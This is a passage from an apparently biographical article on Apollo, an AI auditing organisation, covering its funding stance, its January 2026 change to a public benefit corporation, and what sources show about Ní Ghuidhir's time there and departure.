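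At its launch, Apollo said that ideally all its money would come from philanthropic or public sources, because selling audits could create "perverse incentives". Government contracts fit that preference better than work for AI companies does. In January 2026, Apollo announced that it was leaving its charitable sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

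No source connects Ní Ghuidhir with either the demonstration or the contract.

### After Apollo

The last known Apollo publication to credit Ní Ghuidhir is the auditing post of 13 November 2023. She was not on Apollo's *Team* page in January 2026, so she left between those dates. No known public source gives her present role or shows that she later held a post in UK government AI policy.
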